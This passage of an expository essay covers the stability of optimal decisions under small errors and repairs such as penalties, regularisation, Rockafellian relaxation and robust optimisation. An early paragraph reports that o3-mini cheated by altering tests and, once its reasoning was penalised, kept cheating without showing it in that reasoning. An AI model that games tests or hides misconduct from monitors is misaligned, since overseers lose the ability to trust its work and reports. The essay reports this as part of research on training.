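where the sum runs over all actions b and Q now includes future bonuses. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the action probabilities in any state change by at most

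δ / (2α(1 − γ))

in total variation. The policy is therefore Lipschitz in the reward, meaning that it changes at most in proportion.

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and a single decision, so γ = 0. The rewards are 1.00 for A and 1.01 for B. An error of 0.01 in each, upward for A and downward for B, swaps the rewards and makes A appear better.

| α | Probability of A when it is worse by 0.01 | Probability of A when it is better by 0.01 | Average loss of reward when the answers differ by 0.1 |
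|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 99.995% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.027 |

At α = 0.1, the probability of A changes by just under the bound of 5 percentage points. At α = 0.001, the policy is still continuous, but it changes almost as sharply as it would without a bonus. A larger α makes the policy more stable, but the program chooses the worse answer more often. Xu warns that in a language model, these worse answers can include fabricated statements whose estimated reward is only slightly too low.

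These theorems concern exactly optimal policies. Xu's evidence about real language models is weaker, and much of it reinterprets other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini was trained on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and its rate of attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. The model was exploiting an incomplete reward, which can happen without any tie or discontinuity. When researchers also penalised signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning, some of the cheating continued but no longer showed in the reasoning. Xu treats this change as a policy jump but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

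Xu also trained three versions of a model that handles text and images. Slightly changing one of three reward models led to large differences on safety and human-values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. This is closer to a direct test, but it compares only one trained model per setting. Xu notes that noise in training can also make runs differ, so separating its effect from that of the changes would require repeated runs with the same reward.

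## Repairing a model that fails the tests

When a model fails a test, the modeller can often change it so that small errors do less damage. Each change also alters the problem being solved, so the repair should address the particular way the model failed.

| Failure | Repair | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A small error leaves no feasible decision or makes the value jump | A penalty in place of the constraint | The plan may break the requirement slightly |
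| Ties, or a loss that is almost flat in some direction | Tikhonov regularisation | A bias towards some reference decision |
| Corrupted data hide a good decision | Rockafellian relaxation | The model may ignore a genuine warning |
| An input or distribution known only within a range | Robust optimisation | A higher loss if the best estimate was right |
| Models that all leave something out | A worst case with a penalty for distance from the models | The user has to state how much they fear error |
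| Many decisions that are almost equally good | A report of the near-optimal set | Someone still has to choose |

### Penalties in place of constraints

In Royset's constraint example, x = 3 is the only feasible decision at u = 1, and no decision is feasible at u = 1.01. To repair the model, we drop the constraint and charge θ for each unit of violation:

minimise x² + 1 + θ · max(0, (x − 3)² − 1 + u).

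The table compares the two versions for θ = 100.

| u | Best decision and value with the constraint | Best decision and value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.90, value 9.41 | 2.90, value 9.41 |
| 1 | 3, value 10 | 2.97, value 9.91 |
| 1.01 | None | 2.97, value 10.91 |

Royset uses the second part of the epi-convergence test to explain why penalties work. This part requires a nearby decision that is about as good. A small error changes a continuous penalty only slightly, so the original decision itself meets the requirement. If the model uses a constraint instead, the same error can raise that decision's loss from 10 to infinity. The result assumes a closed set of decisions, continuous functions and a bounded region that contains optimisers of the perturbed problems.

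If the constraint has some slack, the repair can leave the solution unchanged. At u = 0.9 the shadow price is about 8.5, and any θ above that gives exactly the constrained solution, because the penalty for violating the constraint exceeds the improvement in the objective. At u = 1 the shadow price is unbounded, so every finite θ leads to a small violation.

A larger θ reduces the violation but magnifies errors in the constraint. If the true u is 1 but the model uses 1 + δ, the penalised optimal value is

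10 − 9/(1 + θ) + θδ.

In this example, a θ of about 3/√δ balances the two corrections. With δ = 0.01, that gives θ = 30 and keeps each correction to about 0.3, while θ = 1,000 adds 10 to the value. Royset proves that, in general, the solutions approach those of the original constrained problem if θ grows without limit while θ times the error goes to zero, counting only errors that tighten the constraint.

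The same repair works for the factory whose capacity equals its demand of 100 units. If the model adds a cost of 5 for each undelivered unit, the total cost is 140 at a demand of 100 and 140.50 at 100.1. The 5 could be the price of buying a unit from a competitor, which is easier to estimate than an abstract weight.

Royset's main practical example is a model by Brown and Carlyle that US Navy planners use to schedule the few transport ships that resupply battle groups at sea. It tracks each group's food and dry stores, ship fuel, aircraft fuel and ordnance for up to 180 days ahead. The model allows negative stocks, where one would expect a constraint keeping every stock at zero or above. It applies a penalty that grows as a stock falls and a reward for high levels.

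No ship can carry a negative amount of fuel, so a negative figure shows the planner where a shortage occurs and how large it is. With a strict constraint against negative fuel, one unavoidable shortage on one day would make the whole plan infeasible. Royset suggests that the planners have accepted the model partly because its plans are stable.

The same model keeps a strict limit on how much each battle group can hold. Penalties suit only requirements that someone could break by accepting some loss. The penalty must also be continuous, because a fixed fine for any violation, like the flood damage of 1,000, would bring the jump back.

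### Tikhonov regularisation

When a model has ties or is poorly conditioned, the modeller can add a small multiple of the squared distance from a reference decision x₀:

minimise f(x) + (α/2)|x − x₀|², with α > 0.

If f is convex, the new loss is strongly convex with modulus at least α. It therefore has a single optimiser, and an error of δ in the gradient moves that optimiser by at most δ/α.

As α goes to zero, the method selects the optimiser of f that is closest to x₀. Call this decision x†, and let v be the optimal value of f. Suppose the modeller's loss is wrong by at most ε at every decision, and let x be the best decision for the modeller's regularised problem. Comparing x with x† gives

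|x − x₀|² ≤ |x† − x₀|² + 4ε/α,

f(x) ≤ v + 2ε + (α/2)|x† − x₀|².

If α and ε/α both go to zero, x therefore approaches a decision that is optimal for f and no further from x₀ than x†. The only such decision is x† itself, so x approaches x†. The weight α must shrink more slowly than the error ε, just as θ must not grow too fast.

For the shop, take 150 units as the reference and α = 0.001. For p between 0.475 and 0.525, the best order is then

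150 − 1,000(1 − 2p).

As p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the order rises steadily from 130 to 170 instead of jumping from 100 to 200. If p is 0.49, an order of 130 costs 0.60 more than the optimum. But a shop that wrongly assumes p is 0.51 now orders 170, which costs 1.40 more than the optimum, compared with 2 more for the original order of 200.

The repair makes a much larger difference to the investor with two almost identical shares. Adding 0.01 to each share's variance without changing the covariance is the same as Tikhonov regularisation with α = 0.03 and a reference portfolio that holds neither share. It reduces the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature from 199 to 8.6. The table assumes that both shares really earn 5% above the risk-free account and gives regret in percentage points a year.

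| Assumed return on the first share | Repaired weights | Regret before the repair | Regret after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19, 0.19 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 5.1% | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 5.5% | 0.28, 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 6% | 0.36, 0.04 | 2.09 | 0.004 |

The bias appears in the first row, where the investor has the right inputs but holds slightly too little of both shares. Overestimating the first return happens to offset this bias, so the repaired model's regret decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

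The repair sacrifices a large part of the return if the first share really does earn 6%. The original model would then have gained 3.35 points a year by betting heavily on the one-point forecast difference, while the repaired portfolio gains only 1.41, a regret of 1.94. Suppose the difference is either entirely real or entirely a mistake. The repair then lowers the average regret if the investor puts the chance that it is real below about 52%.

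González-Sanz and Nutz (2026), in *Stability of Quadratically Regularized Optimal Transport*, analyse a quadratic penalty in the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest cost. Suppose there are two suppliers and two customers, each handling half the goods, and each supplier saves g per unit by serving its nearer customer. Without a penalty, every unit goes to the nearer customer however small g is, and all of them switch if g becomes negative. With a penalty weight of ε, the share going to the nearer customer is

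1/2 + g/(4ε),

up to a maximum of 1. At ε = 0.1, a saving of 0.01 sends 52.5% of the goods to the nearer customer, and a saving of 0.2 or more sends all of them. An entropy penalty would keep some goods on every route.

González-Sanz and Nutz prove that, for continuous distributions that meet certain conditions, small changes in the two distributions, the transport costs and ε change the optimal plan at most proportionally. The guarantee weakens as ε shrinks.

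### When corrupted data hide a good decision

A newsvendor buys papers for $1, sells them for $2 and goes bankrupt after any day that ends in a loss. Demand is 2 papers with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. The best order is 3, with an average profit of $2.50. If faulty records put demand at 1 paper on 1% of days and at 2 on 24%, ordering 3 appears to risk bankruptcy, so the model recommends 2, with a calculated average profit of $1.98. It would still recommend 2 if the records put demand at 1 paper on only one day in a million.

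A worst-case method can't repair this model, because it would give the false record even more weight. Royset and colleagues, from whom this example comes, instead let the model correct its own probabilities at a price. If scenario i has recorded probability pᵢ and loss fᵢ(x), their Rockafellian relaxation is

minimise Σ (pᵢ + uᵢ) fᵢ(x) + θ Σ |uᵢ|

over both the decision x and the corrections uᵢ, where the corrected probabilities must still be valid. For the newsvendor with θ = 2, the best correction moves the 1% from a demand of 1 to a demand of 3. The penalty is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and the recommended order is 3 again. Any θ below 27 gives the same order.

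If the record is right and demand is 1 paper on 1% of days, using the relaxed model will bankrupt the newsvendor within a few months. A modeller should therefore use it only with independent reasons to suspect the data.

The recorded outcomes can be wrong, as can their probabilities. In an earlier example, the best decision jumped from 0 to 1 when an outcome of 0 became 0.001. Royset and colleagues also allow each outcome to shift, with a penalty of λ/2 times the square of the shift. With λ = 10,000, moving 0.001 back to 0 adds a penalty of 0.005. The decision 0 then has a loss of 0.755, against 1 for the decision 1, so the model correctly gives 0 as the best decision.

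If the penalty on the probabilities is (θ/2) Σ uᵢ² and no corrected probability would be negative, we can work out the best correction for each x. The model then minimises

Σ pᵢfᵢ(x) − (1/(2θ)) Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄(x) is the plain average of the losses. The method therefore favours decisions whose losses vary a lot between scenarios, which is the opposite of caution. Royset and colleagues call this "negative regularization".

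With the squared penalty, solutions approach the true ones if θ grows without limit while θ times the squared error in the probabilities goes to zero. For probabilities estimated from n observations, θ should grow slightly more slowly than n. With the absolute-value penalty, a large enough fixed θ works, so the modeller doesn't need to know how fast the error shrinks.

Royset and colleagues tested the method on pictures of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, after giving 65% of the 18,623 training images wrong labels. They alternated between training a neural network for ten passes through the data and reducing the weight of images that it fitted badly. This procedure is a heuristic, because choosing the decision and the probabilities together is hard even when choosing either alone is easy. The network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images levelled off at about 72%.

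*Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations* (Tian and Royset, 2025) extends the approach to discontinuous losses and chance constraints, which require an event to have at least a given probability. One example minimises x² subject to x equalling an unknown ξ with probability at least 0.5, where ξ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy the constraint, and x = 0 is optimal. If the modelled probability that ξ = 0 is 0.499, only x = 1 is feasible and the minimum of x² jumps from 0 to 1.

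Their repair adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall in probability. With a penalty weight of 10, the objective is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 at x = 0 and still 1 at x = 1, so the minimiser is x = 0. A weight above 1,000 would bring back the wrong answer, so here too the weight times the error has to be small. For probabilities estimated from n independent observations, Tian and Royset show that a weight growing more slowly than √(n / log log n) is safe.

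Penalising the shortfall is not enough when the outcomes themselves are slightly wrong. Suppose a bridge operator lets a lorry cross only if the probability that it weighs at most 40 tonnes is at least 0.6. The true probability is 0.7, which includes a 0.4 probability that it weighs exactly 40 tonnes. If the scales record 40 tonnes as 40.001, the measured probability falls to 0.3. The shortfall is then 0.3, and making the scales' error smaller does not reduce it. Tian and Royset therefore also smooth the event, so that a weight just over 40 tonnes counts as almost acceptable. If a weight's score falls steadily from 1 at 40 tonnes to 0 at 40.1, the recorded 40.001 scores 0.99 and the lorry may cross. But a lorry that really weighs 40.05 tonnes scores 0.5, so an operator with a strict safety limit should not use this repair.

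### Robust and distributionally robust optimisation

Robust optimisation chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over a set U of possible inputs:

minimise over x the maximum of f(x, θ) over θ in U.

If the constraints are uncertain too, the decision has to satisfy them for every input in U. A town that expects between 290 and 310 centimetres of water would build a wall 310 centimetres high.

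When the uncertain input is a probability distribution, the method is called distributionally robust optimisation, and U is the ambiguity set. Suppose the shop thinks that p lies between 0.39 and 0.59. The average cost could then be as high as 59 for an order of 100 and 61 for an order of 200, but it is 50 for an order of 150 whatever p is. The robust order is therefore 150. If the estimate of 0.49 is right, this order costs 1 more on average than an order of 100, and if p is 0.39, it costs 11 more.

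Robustness also worsened the objective value only slightly in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear programs. But Tian and Royset warn that robust methods can be too pessimistic when constraints are tight. If the factory with a capacity of 100 had to meet every demand from 99 to 101, it would have no feasible plan. The model would need more capacity or a penalty for unmet demand.

A robust decision can also jump when the set changes slightly. Raising the shop's upper limit for p from 0.499 to 0.501 raises its robust order from 100 to 150, although the guaranteed cost rises only from 49.90 to 50.

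### When every model is probably wrong

A decision-maker who uses an ambiguity set takes every distribution inside it equally seriously and ignores every distribution outside it. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that call for a more gradual treatment. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities are flawed in unknown ways.

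Hansen and Sargent proposed a criterion that allows for all three, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived it from axioms about preferences. The decision-maker starts from a set Q of structured models, which have some scientific or practical justification, and ranks each decision x by

V(x) = min over all p of { expected utility of x under p + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

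Here p can be any distribution, R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is a positive number. Distributions outside Q have no justification of their own, so the criterion gives them less weight the further they are from the structured models. A smaller λ means a greater fear of misspecification. As λ tends to infinity, the criterion becomes the worst case over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also allow other measures of distance.

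The axioms begin with comparisons that even a cautious person would accept, where one decision beats another under every structured model after allowing for misspecification. This leaves many pairs of decisions unranked, and the criterion ranks those by each decision's worst case.

The shop has two states, high demand and low demand, and its utility is minus its cost. Suppose the structured models put p anywhere from 0.45 to 0.49. For any order below 150, the worst of these is 0.49, where the best order is 100. A shop that worries only about which structured model is right therefore orders 100. If it also fears that all of them are wrong, its best order is

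150 − (λ/2) · ln(0.51/0.49),

or 100 if this figure is lower. Any λ above about 2,500 leaves the order at 100. At λ = 1,000 the order is 130, and at λ = 100 it is 148.

We can compare three orders to see how the criterion works at λ = 1,000. An order of 100 costs 49 on average at p = 0.49, but its penalised worst case is 50.25. For an order of 130, the worst distribution has p = 0.5, where the expected cost is 50. Its divergence from 0.49 is 0.0002, so the penalty is 0.20 and the penalised worst case is 49.80. For an order of 150, the penalised worst case is 50.

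This criterion also removes the jump in the shop's order. With a single structured model and λ = 1,000, the order rises smoothly from 130 to 170 as the model's p goes from 0.49 to 0.51, almost exactly as it did under Tikhonov regularisation with α = 0.001. But the criterion, like the diagnostics based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives no protection against outcomes that every structured model rules out.

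An ambiguity set does not specify how it should change as new data arrive. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, address this by separating a person's beliefs about the models from that person's dislike of ambiguity. They represent the beliefs with a probability distribution over the models, which they update using Bayes' rule. A separate setting represents the dislike of ambiguity and determines how far the ambiguity set extends around the average model. They treat misspecification in a further step, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

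For example, one such setting caps the weight on any model at twice its believed probability. With 100 weeks of records, the shop's beliefs about p centre on 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its ambiguity set runs from about 0.45 to 0.53. This includes 0.5, so the robust order is 150. With 10,000 weeks, the set shrinks to between 0.486 and 0.494, and the robust order returns to 100. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the sets shrink like this whenever the beliefs concentrate on one model and the models vary continuously with their parameters in total variation.

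They also show that simply averaging over models can go wrong. Banks measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a bank will lose either 100 or nothing, and two equally credible models put the probability of the loss at 0 and 20%. Over the worst 10% of cases, the expected shortfall is 0 under the first model and 100 under the second, an average of 50. If both models had put the probability at 10%, the expected shortfall would have been 100. The disagreement between the models halves the measured risk, although it should worry a cautious bank more.

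### Reporting the near-optimal set

Some users don't need a single answer. A warehouse manager can work with a range of orders, and a planner may prefer several good plans to one optimum that is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. For these users, the modeller can leave the loss as it is and report every decision whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum.

For a convex loss and a fixed convex feasible set, the near-optimal set changes continuously even when the optimiser jumps. Suppose an error changes the loss of each decision by at most δ. A decision x that was within ε of optimal is then within ε + 2δ. If we move it a fraction

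2δ/(ε + 2δ)

of the way towards the new optimiser, convexity brings it back within ε. At p = 0.49 and a tolerance of 2, the shop's near-optimal orders run from 98 to 200. If p is really 0.488, δ is 0.2 and the fraction is 1/6, so an order of 200 has to move by 1/6 of its distance from 100, or about 17 units. The new range indeed runs from 98 to 183. With a tolerance close to zero the fraction would be close to 1, and the guarantee would be worthless.

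Ferger proves a related result for random losses, without assuming convexity. If the losses epi-converge in distribution, the sets of near-optimal decisions also converge in distribution, in a sense that corresponds to upper hemicontinuity. An estimated set could still leave out some decisions that belong in it. To be sure that it includes the truly best decision, the modeller can set the tolerance to twice the largest plausible error in the loss, as in the earlier test for jumps.

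With many variables, nobody can list the whole set, and a range for each variable can mislead. For example, if two plants together must produce about 10 units, either may produce anything from 0 to 10, but they cannot both produce 10. A few complete plans that differ as much as possible are more useful.

### The repair adds an input of its own

Penalties, regularisation and robust sets all require a number that was not in the original model, such as θ, α, λ or the size of the set. One could object that the modeller has only replaced one uncertain input with another.

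One reply is that the new input often matters much less than the old one. Royset proves that the optimal value of a regularised problem changes continuously with the weight, even at a weight of zero, and that limits of optimisers remain optimal. This requires a continuous loss and regulariser, a closed feasible set and a common bound on the optimisers. For the investor who assumes 6% when the truth is 5%, the regret is 0.013 points if 0.005 is added to each variance, 0.016 if 0.02 is added and 2.09 if nothing is added. Halving or doubling the original 0.01 therefore makes little difference. The reply is weaker for robust sets, because the shop's robust order jumps when the limit on p crosses 0.5.

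The modeller can also choose the number for a reason:

- **From a real price.** The factory can use what it would pay a competitor for each missing unit.
- **From the size of the error.** The rules for θ and α show how the weight should change as the data improve, although they leave a constant to choose.
- **From beliefs about the error.** Suppose the real difference between the two shares' returns and the error in its forecast are both normally distributed around zero. The added variance that minimises average regret from betting on the difference is then 0.0004 × (standard deviation of the error / standard deviation of the real difference)². Adding 0.01 is right for an investor who thinks the errors are typically five times as large as the real differences.
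- **From the amount of data.** The shop can set λ so that, for its original order of 100, the worst-case distribution is about as far from the forecast as the truth usually is. With 100 weeks of records, this divergence is about 0.005, which gives a λ of about 500 and an order of 140.
- **From trial runs.** Royset and colleagues chose θ = 0.4 for their image experiment after pilot runs with 12 combinations of settings. Such runs should use trustworthy data that played no part in the fitting, which may be hard to find if corruption is the problem.

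Part of the choice depends on a preference that no data can settle. Hansen and Sargent describe a trade-off between best guesses and the bad outcomes that could occur if those guesses are wrong. Considering only best guesses ignores real dangers, but focusing only on bad outcomes may lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal times. Users therefore have to state how much they dislike uncertainty, just as they have to state how much a disappointed customer costs.

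The modeller should test the repaired model again, with the new number, λ, among the inputs. If the shop considers any λ from 250 to 1,000 reasonable, its order lies between 145 and 130. At p = 0.49 these orders differ in expected cost by only 0.30, so the choice of λ within this range hardly matters.
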